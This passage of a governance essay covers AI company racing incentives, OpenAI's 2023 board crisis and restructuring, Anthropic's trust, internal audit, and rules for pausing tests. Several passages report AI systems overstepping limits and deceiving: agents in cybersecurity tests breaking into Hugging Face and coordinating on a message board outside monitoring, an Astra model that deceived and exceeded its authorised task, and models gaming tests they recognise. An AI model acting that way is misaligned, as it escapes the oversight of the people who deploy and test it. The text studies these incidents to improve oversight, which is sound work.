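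In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company can justify taking risks by citing a rival only if its lead Δ is smaller than the enmity e. A company with a lead of 0.3 can be completely safe if e is 0.3, but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster if e is 1. Outsiders can estimate a company's lead from test scores, but e is largely its leaders' judgement of how bad it would be for someone else to win. The worse they think their rivals are, the more danger they can justify creating. That belief may be sincere, and for some rivals correct, but it also suits the leaders' commercial interests.

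People can also be sincerely wrong about how close a rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt to take the prospect of a German atomic bomb seriously. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

One way to judge whether competition is a company's reason for not pausing or only an excuse is to see whether it supports rules that would also bind its rivals. A leader who would like to slow down but fears being overtaken should welcome such rules, while one who wants to race should oppose them or support them only for the distant future. In 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation and wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Some critics suspect a different motive and warn, as Fudenberg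 and Koh note, that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. Support for a specific rule that would burden Anthropic more than its competitors would be more convincing than support for regulation in general.

Even companies that sincerely wanted an agreement would struggle to verify each other's compliance. Mills's sources say that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, so neither can tell from the other's products how far ahead the other is or whether it has slowed down.

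## Boards and trusts: OpenAI in 2023 and the structures that followed

A company's directors can ask to see everything it has, including unreleased models that rivals can't inspect, and they can usually dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed on 21 November to take him back.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and its directors owed loyalty to the mission rather than to investors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, who became a director in 2018, testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". This structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

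McCauley was a witness in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its charitable purpose. Many of the people behind the dismissal gave evidence under oath in the trial, held in spring 2026. Musk owns a rival AI company, and his lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest, but OpenAI's lawyers could question the same witnesses.

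### What the directors say they didn't know

In a May 2024 podcast, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on the board in 2023, said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and "in some cases" lied outright to the board (Fortune, 2024). Her examples concerned the launch of ChatGPT, an investment fund and the company's safety procedures.

The directors learned about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account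 agrees with Toner's.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that this happened but doubts that it was misconduct. The model underlying ChatGPT had been publicly available since March 2022, the chatbot was a safer version of it, and nobody foresaw how popular it would become. Altman would clearly have been at fault if he had broken a rule about what to tell the board, but no such rule is known. This is a fair defence of Altman, but it makes the board look worse, because without a rule the directors heard only what the chief executive thought worth mentioning.

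The second example is the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. Toner said Altman hadn't told the board that he owned it, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company has said that his ownership was a temporary legal arrangement and that he had no personal stake. Even if that is true, the directors needed to know that he owned the fund to judge for themselves how independent he was.

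The third example matters most for safety. Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, gave a similar account under oath, saying Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

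The model was GPT-4 Turbo. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed the allegation was true without judging whether it was. His reasoning is sound, because directors who can't rely on one assurance about a safety review have to doubt the others too. Altman told the court he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

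### How the directors built their case

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition in October 2025 he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left in 2023, which cut the board from nine members to six, so four votes were now enough to remove him.

Sutskever confided in Toner, and the three directors who didn't work at OpenAI (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora) asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't tell Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the directors' discussions, he "would just find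 a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever recalled that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo named other executives who had supposedly witnessed the events, but he hadn't spoken to them. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested that the directors talk to some of them but didn't know whether anyone had. He also admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

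The directors also had their own experience of Altman, and Sutskever's memo may have confirmed what they already thought. But much of the written case against Altman came from one executive through another. Both have since founded AI companies of their own, which gives them some reason to disparage a competitor. Sutskever also had a reason to soften his criticism of OpenAI, because he still had a financial interest in it and believed it was probably paying his lawyers.

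If the directors had questioned managers openly, Altman would soon have heard about it. Because they kept quiet, they had to depend on whoever came to them. An internal audit unit that reported to the board could have checked the claims as part of its normal work, without signalling that the directors were thinking of dismissing anyone.

Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors may also have rushed because they worried that their majority wouldn't last. In October, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever, who needed her vote to remove Altman a month later, said he and Altman had discussed removing her from the board and that he had at one point supported the idea.

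### Why the dismissal lasted four days

In an essay quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI #10*, Altman wrote that he learned of his dismissal on a video call and that the board published its announcement right after he hung up. The announcement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman left with him. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that the two men were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup."

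Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, got no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and thought of the affair as "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). Within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, The American Bazaar reported. On the Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft (Fortune (2023)). He told the court he had wanted to keep them from starting another company or joining Google or Musk.

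More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees admired Altman, but they also had money at stake, because the company had been preparing a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

A simple model shows how much Microsoft's offer could matter. Suppose an employee's position at OpenAI is worth 1 if the company survives and nothing if half the staff leave, which the employee thinks will happen with probability p. Staying is then worth 1 − p. If the best job elsewhere is worth 0.3, the employee should leave only if p is above 0.7. If Microsoft offers a job worth 0.9, the employee should leave if p is above 0.1. A small doubt about whether colleagues will stay is then enough reason to leave, whether or not the employee thinks the directors were right, and if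 everyone reasons this way, the doubt proves correct. Signing a letter is an even smaller step than leaving, so the 700 signatures are weak evidence of what the staff thought of the case against Altman.

Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but he himself soon signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He told the court he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Murati testified that she too had feared the company "completely blowing up".

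In his deposition, Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would go against the mission. Toner replied, as he remembered it, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity may have to give up its own business. But Nadella testified that the technology would not simply disappear if OpenAI imploded, and the staff were threatening to continue the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have had no say.

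On the Saturday, the directors discussed an alternative, a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea but found the other directors much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board when Altman returned. The jury in 2026 saw text messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors, so the chief executive and his largest investor were discussing who should supervise him.

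Secrecy let the directors reach a decision and probably also kept them from defending it. It would have helped if they had lined up a lasting successor, briefed Microsoft shortly beforehand and had examples ready for the staff. But each extra person who knew about the plan would have made it more likely that Altman heard of it first. Publishing the evidence might also have exposed Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive.

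### What the review and the trial settled

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the underlying report.

According to that summary, the old board's announcement had described its reasons accurately. The directors had lost trust in Altman and had acted within their "broad discretion", though WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They had moved too fast, without notifying key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer, and they hadn't expected to destabilise the company.

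OpenAI's new board cited the review when it expressed full confidence in Altman, but that last finding is narrow. Very little conduct requires a board to dismiss a chief executive, and directors may do so for much less. The summary doesn't state whether Altman had been honest with the board, though its criticism of the process supports his complaint that nobody asked for his side.

WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. That finding and Toner's complaint about inaccurate safety information can both be right. Most of the directors' information about danger came through Altman, and they had stopped believing him, though they didn't think that a particular product was dangerous. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

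The new directors were in an awkward position to judge the affair because they had watched the crisis unfold, and a finding against Altman could have set it off again. There is no evidence that this influenced WilmerHale, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors on the special committee, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

The trial didn't resolve the matter either. After deliberating for two hours, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Earlier in the trial, Altman was asked on cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy and replied, "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

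### The OpenAI Foundation

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is registered, and California, where it operates, have legal authority over charities, and they objected. Under the arrangement that took effect in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit.

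The terms are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and, in more detail, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

| Subject | What the terms provide | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The right lasts only while the Foundation keeps its special "Class N" shares |
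| Major changes | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue new shares that vote on directors | Everyday business doesn't need this approval |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Somebody first has to recognise an issue as one of safety or security |
| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model within OpenAI's risk thresholds | The committee has to know that something is wrong |
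| Notice to California | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in its own rights | The terms don't require notice of a dangerous model |

The clause in the third row goes further than OpenAI had wanted. Under its original proposal, directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise that campaign, counted this clause and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings" (Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*).

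A director can still easily satisfy the clause in good faith without slowing the company down. One who believes that a less careful company will otherwise build artificial general intelligence first can conclude that the mission requires speed. Competition then affects the decision even if no one mentions shareholders.

The states can enforce the terms. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. California can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the major changes. In 2023, the directors had no outside body with the power to support them. An attorney general isn't vulnerable to staff threatening to resign. However, the agreement gives the state much more say over OpenAI's structure than over its models.

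In May 2026, Taylor, who chairs the board, testified that seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. The terms required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. On a board of eight, that would still leave six directors overseeing a company they also direct.

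One advantage of this overlap is that directors who attend the company's board meetings see its papers, whereas an entirely separate board could end up as uninformed as the one that learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. But these directors also share responsibility for the decisions they are reviewing. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman", which may be true but is difficult to check from outside. The terms also provide for annual training, given by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers, to remind those who sit on both boards that their duty is to the mission.

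The Foundation is also one of the company's largest investors. One of OpenAI's lawyers put the Foundation's stake at about $200 billion in May 2026, when investors valued the whole company at $852 billion. If a delayed launch reduced the value of that stake by 5%, the Foundation would lose $10 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors could easily come to see protecting the share price as part of the mission.

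Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). He is nearly right, but the nonprofit's board did try to impose its judgement once, in November 2023, and within days most of the directors who tried had left the board. The 2025 terms give the Foundation clearer legal rights, but nothing in them would stop the staff from threatening to leave again.

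### What the Safety and Security Committee hears

Kolter's committee has four members. Fortune (2025) describes his job as one of the most important in the technology industry. He told the Associated Press that the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just catastrophes. California's terms also include an "effective approval right" for the committee over the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has this right.

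Most of what the committee hears comes from the managers it oversees. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, it said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". Under the 2025 terms, Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives all the information the company regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it shares with them about safety. This gives him the same safety information as the directors, but it doesn't help if management doesn't share that information with any of them.

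The rule about major releases also leaves gaps. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle, so it may not have counted as major, and the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion were not releases. The committee existed on both occasions, but neither of OpenAI's public accounts describes it intervening beforehand.

The committee has a few sources of information that Altman doesn't control. In March 2024 the board created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and California's SB 53 now requires companies to pass internal safety reports to directors every quarter. The three researchers dismissed in October 2026 addressed their public letter to the committee. All of these depend on someone deciding to speak up. The committee would learn more if a few technical staff worked for it directly and could see test results before management summarised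 them.

Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality (Tech-Now, *Who Is Zico Kolter*). The slowdown of the Astra model's release in August 2026 does not necessarily mean that the committee intervened. The company told Axios that its preparedness framework required the slowdown (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and the framework leaves such decisions to the chief executive in the first instance.

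A committee can have influence without using its veto, because managers may fix problems before a meeting to avoid an argument. From outside, it would look the same as a committee that approves everything. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the two apart by publishing how many times the committee has asked for a delay or an extra safeguard, without naming the models. If a diligent committee would object to one major release in ten, it would let all of twenty releases pass only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A count of zero after twenty releases would therefore be a bad sign, though not proof, and a count of three or four would be reassuring.

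### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic with a different structure. It has always been a company rather than a charity, with investors and a conventional board. In September 2023 it announced that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would choose some, and eventually most, of its directors.

Anthropic's trust has five seats. The company picked the first trustees, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. Trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's wealth depends on the business, and the chief executive sits on the Foundation's board.

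The trust's power comes from a special class of shares that carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to build a technology company, but neither is known for work on AI safety. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in court about the directors who joined its board after the crisis. A board needs some members who can tell when a safety report is weak, as well as people who understand business.

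The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, and those directors would face the same problem as OpenAI's in 2023, because Anthropic's staff could leave just as easily and rivals would be just as eager to hire them. One possible difference is that many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI, so they might be more willing than OpenAI's were to accept a dismissal on safety grounds if the directors could explain it.

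Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic gave no percentages in its announcement. The company explained that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting, which is reasonable for an untested design. But a trustee who expects to annoy investors has to consider that those investors could abolish the post. At OpenAI, the Foundation has to agree to any cut in its own rights and notify California's attorney general first. Attorneys general have no comparable role at Anthropic, because it was never a charity.

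The trust receives Anthropic's risk reports together with the internal criticism of them, which is better safety information than Kolter's committee is guaranteed under OpenAI's published terms. The criticism makes it harder for Anthropic's chief executive to present a disputed conclusion as settled. But the trustees usually see the report and the criticism after he has approved the report, and they have to approve it themselves only in some cases.

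The trust is not known to have stopped a release or removed a director. It was in place in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, so the trustees either agreed with the change, lost the argument or had no power to prevent it. The trust may still have influenced decisions in private. The delay to Anthropic's next model in November isn't evidence of this, because Amodei presented it as the company's own choice.

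### What a share listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. A listing brings in new owners who may not know about the trust, and gives them a daily share price by which to judge the company's decisions. If the directors dismissed a popular chief executive, or halted a model that investors were counting on, the price would fall within minutes. OpenAI's directors didn't face this pressure in 2023, because the company had no publicly traded shares.

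A listing doesn't necessarily make the trust easier to abolish. Suppose the 2023 supermajority rule still applies and requires 85% of all votes (an invented figure). If small investors hold 20% of the votes and half of those are never cast, at most 90% can be gathered, so a single shareholder with just over 5% could block abolition. The outcome depends mainly on who holds the votes. At Meta, Zuckerberg has kept control through a class of shares with ten votes each, although outside investors own most of the company.

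The listing also affects which shareholders can sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of those it affects. In an unlisted company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Some of Anthropic's researchers probably have that much, whereas 2% of the company would cost billions of dollars.

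A fund could bring such a lawsuit to complain that the directors had given up too much profit for the sake of caution, or a worried employee could complain that they had taken too many risks to make money. Both would find it hard to win, because Delaware's courts give directors wide latitude if they are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision. But this rule gives directors a reason to inform themselves, and a lawsuit could force the company to hand over records showing what they knew.

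Listed companies also have to disclose serious risks and who controls the company in filings to investors, and they face penalties for misleading statements. Trustees and directors can read these filings too. Management still prepares them, but lawyers and auditors check parts of them, and executives have more to lose from a false statement in a filing than from an optimistic briefing to trustees or directors.

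Ortutay and O'Brien reported that OpenAI was also moving towards a listing in May 2026. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors as long as it kept its Class N shares. But its directors could then see, on any trading day, how many billions a safety decision had cost the charity.

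## Safety functions inside the company: internal audit, escalation rules and power to stop a release

Every day, an AI company makes decisions that affect safety, but its directors meet only occasionally. Between meetings, the company depends on its staff to notice a danger, tell the right person and stop the work if necessary. The decisions at OpenAI and Meta went wrong at different points in this process, and each kind of failure has its own proposed remedy.

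| What goes wrong | Proposed remedy | Known adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors hear about risk mainly from the managers they oversee | Internal auditors who report to the board | Little sign of any that cover AI safety as a whole |
| Nobody knows who may stop a test | Written decision rights, and a pause when in doubt | OpenAI announced both in August 2026, partly as plans |
| Executives overrule an objection and nobody above them hears of it | A written record, a written answer and a route around those executives | Anthropic sends internal criticism of its risk reports to its board |
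| Leaders give a safety team too few resources | A budget those leaders can't cut | No known example |
| Staff keep quiet about mistakes and near misses | Confidential reporting without punishment | Anonymous channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, but no industry-wide system |

### The three lines of defence

Many large companies, especially banks, divide risk management among three groups. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) sets out how an AI company could do the same.

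The first line is the managers who build and sell the products. They own the risks, meaning they must find, reduce and answer for them. At an AI laboratory, these would be the research leads and the executives above them. The second line is the specialists in risk management, law and compliance, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

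In the invented case of the twenty reruns, the researcher's team lead belongs to the first line, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does roughly the work of the second. Internal audit is better at catching repeated failures than single ones. An auditor would probably not have kept that warning from being lost, because auditors don't review every launch as it happens. But some months later an auditor might compare testers' notes with the Capabilities Reports, find several such doubts missing from the reports, and tell the directors.

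The three-line arrangement became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%. Both surveys probably overstate adoption, because all respondents worked in internal audit.

Schuett looked for good studies of whether the arrangement reduces risk and found none. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Their perception may have been accurate, or the audits may only have reassured them.

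Critics say that the first line has strong incentives to put profit before safety, and that the second often lacks the independence and expertise to object. They add that the extra layers create a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Several departments approved Meta's chatbot rules, which suggests that this can happen. Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but thinks the result depends mostly on how a company sets up the three lines.

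### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, starts from the difficulty directors have in overseeing risk, which is their legal responsibility. Outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. In a company with both posts, the chief risk officer reports to the board on the size of the risks, and the head of internal audit advises it on how reliable that assessment is.

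A test for dangerous capabilities can be wrongly reassuring. The company may have tested for the wrong capabilities, or the model may behave differently outside the laboratory. The people building the model often run the tests during training, and they want it to succeed. The tests also measure only what a model does, so a model that behaved well because it recognised a test would pass. Schuett suggests that internal auditors examine how the company chooses its tests, challenge favourable readings of the results, and hire outsiders to attack its security. Whistleblowers could also bring secret material to the auditors, who are independent of management, without taking it outside the company.

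OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover its cybersecurity tests, and auditors might have found this gap before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor with little knowledge of AI could have found it by comparing a list of tests with a list of what the software covered. Directors could then have asked the executives to explain the gap.

Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether an internal audit unit would have changed anything in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis. He also expects auditors to annoy senior researchers and delay releases. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that took further weeks or months to correct. He argues that such delays can be in a company's interest, and points to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard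 made mistakes in a demonstration. However, this example shows only that investors punish embarrassing mistakes, and they may not punish a small risk of catastrophe that they can't see.

Executives can also capture the auditors, such as by influencing their careers or by treating the cooperative ones as colleagues and the others as a nuisance. The profession's standards are meant to prevent this by having the board approve the audit budget and the choice of head of audit. This works less well if the chief executive dominates the board. Schuett recommends using outside auditors in addition to internal ones, but warns that few people know both AI and auditing.

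*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares internal audits of models, systems and governance. Model audits check whether tests and safeguards work. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, can delay a release and soon go out of date. By the paper's figures, a major model appears about every 110 days, so an annual model audit would be out of date for most of the year. System audits cover areas such as security, monitoring and incident response. Governance audits cover who has authority over which decisions and how warnings reach the board. They are the cheapest, and they stay valid longest because companies change their committees less often than their models.

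A company starting from nothing should probably begin with governance and systems. OpenAI's failures before the Hugging Face intrusion were largely in these two areas, and it already employs many people who test models.

### Who may stop a test?

As of 27 June 2026, OpenAI had published no rule on whether its on-call staff should stop a test because agents were misbehaving. In its August report, OpenAI described a new protocol for such cases. When its monitoring software flags worrying behaviour, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

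A rule that calls for a pause when the responder is unsure reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. The responder doesn't have to persuade a research lead that the test is dangerous. The rule also gives the responder some protection from blame if the alert is false.

The new rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June. The responders explained the alert as the result of a hacking test, and a tired responder could easily treat an explained alert as a false one. But in August OpenAI was also still drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. Its examples include "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination", which would clearly have covered the agents' message board. The list may therefore matter more than the 30-minute limit.

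The protocol will also specify which teams must respond, who may pause or isolate a system, and who may approve a restart. OpenAI is building tools to halt every test of a particular type at once and to shut a test down automatically if nobody answers the page. Automatic shutdown would be especially useful at weekends, when fewer experienced people are available.

The weak point is the word "conclusively". If severe alerts arrive every day and most are harmless, staff will be tempted to close them on a plausible guess, and after a few quiet months that could become normal. Internal auditors could check for this with little effort by re-examining a random sample of closed alerts. If 5% of the closed alerts were real, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

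### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and release decisions, checked major contracts against the policy, made sure that safety work had enough resources, and told the board promptly about breaches that created a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

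Having one officer avoids the problem of several approvers each relying on the others, but that officer must judge whether decisions they helped make comply with the policy. When Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's responsible scaling officer in 2024, he was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. This gave him the authority to get things done, but in Schuett's terms it put him in both the first line, which builds the systems and manages their risks, and the second, which oversees that work.

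Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches partly makes up for this, because staff can use it without going through the officer. But the channel depends on someone making a report, whereas an internal auditor would look for breaches without waiting for one.

In its first review of its own compliance, published in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to other tests. It also acknowledged that standard techniques might have got slightly better performance from its models in some tests. It judged that none of this had created much risk.

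The missed deadline was the easiest of these faults to find and probably the least important. The doubt about the models' performance matters more, because a test that underestimates a model could miss a dangerous ability. Schuett worries that staff will adopt a "box-ticking mindset" and comply with a safety framework only superficially, because a pause would cost their company so much. Auditors can fall into the same habit, because it is easier to show that a test was late than that it was weak.

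### Objections in writing

In the disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people had raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers had followed procedure when overruling them. The paper therefore proposes that companies record every safety objection formally, answer it in writing, and escalate it to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release.

A written record, a reasoned answer and an automatic route to the directors would have had different effects in the known cases. At OpenAI, the email exchange about monitoring already provided a record and an answer, but there seems to have been no automatic route to the directors. At Meta, safety staff wrote down their objections to romantic chatbots, but the published messages contain no reasoned reply from Zuckerberg. Having to write one might have made him narrow his decision, or at least have shown whether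 he understood the objection.

Written objections also create evidence for lawsuits. New Mexico's case against Meta used internal messages of this kind, and a cautious lawyer might advise staff to raise doubts by phone. That would leave no written record, so a company would have to require one before launch. A researcher could also use the process to reopen every lost argument. Limiting answers to a page and escalating only objections about serious harm would keep the work manageable.

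Barkett and colleagues also recommend the pre-mortem, an exercise in which staff imagine before a launch that it has failed and write down the decisions that could have caused the failure. It might have helped with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Some OpenAI staff were already discussing sycophancy on Slack, and staff asked to imagine the most likely complaint might well have named it.

The paper warns that new rules alone probably won't be enough, because organisations drift towards danger even while following their rules. Its most demanding proposal is a safety organisation that can delay or halt a release and that managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't have this power.

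A fair argument against such a veto is that the safety team would have reason to use it too often, since people blame the team for an accident but rarely thank it for a product that came out on time. A temporary veto would limit this problem. The head of safety could halt a release for two weeks, for example, and the halt would end unless the board extended it. Executives couldn't simply ignore the objection, and the directors would hear about it while there was still time to act.

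### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has cancelled a model launch over safety findings. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported its actions.

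This counts against the view that OpenAI's leaders always put the schedule first. It doesn't show that the safety team can stop a release on its own, because neither article identifies who made the decision. Jain's team may have insisted, or Altman may have readily agreed that a deceptive model would embarrass the company two months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

The Astra decision was also easier than the one about GPT-4o in April 2025. Jain could point to two tests on which the new model did worse than the old one, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only an impression, and the figures were favourable. OpenAI had also learned from the intrusion what can happen when a model exceeds its task. A company's tests for a danger are likely to be better, and easier to defend, if it has already experienced that danger rather than only imagined it.

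### The Superalignment team's computing budget

A safety team that can't run its experiments has little to report, whatever its formal powers. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly pledged to give the team 20% of the company's computing resources.

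The original promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years, although it sounded like a permanent fifth of the total. If a company's computing power quadrupled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, 20% of the starting amount would be 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two.

By most accounts the team didn't get even that. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" in its last months. That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never come close to providing the promised 20%. Leike also said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune (2024)). OpenAI then dissolved the team but said the work would continue elsewhere in the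 company.

Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that they also said they didn't know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They may have meant it, but they were talking about releases, while Leike's complaint was about resources for long-term research. Product teams were probably short of computing power too, so refusing it to safety researchers wasn't necessarily hostile.

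When leaders refuse a safety team's request for computing power, the decision looks like ordinary budgeting. The team never gets far enough to produce a finding or an objection that someone would have to overrule. The leaders may sincerely think, month after month, that a product needs the computing power more.

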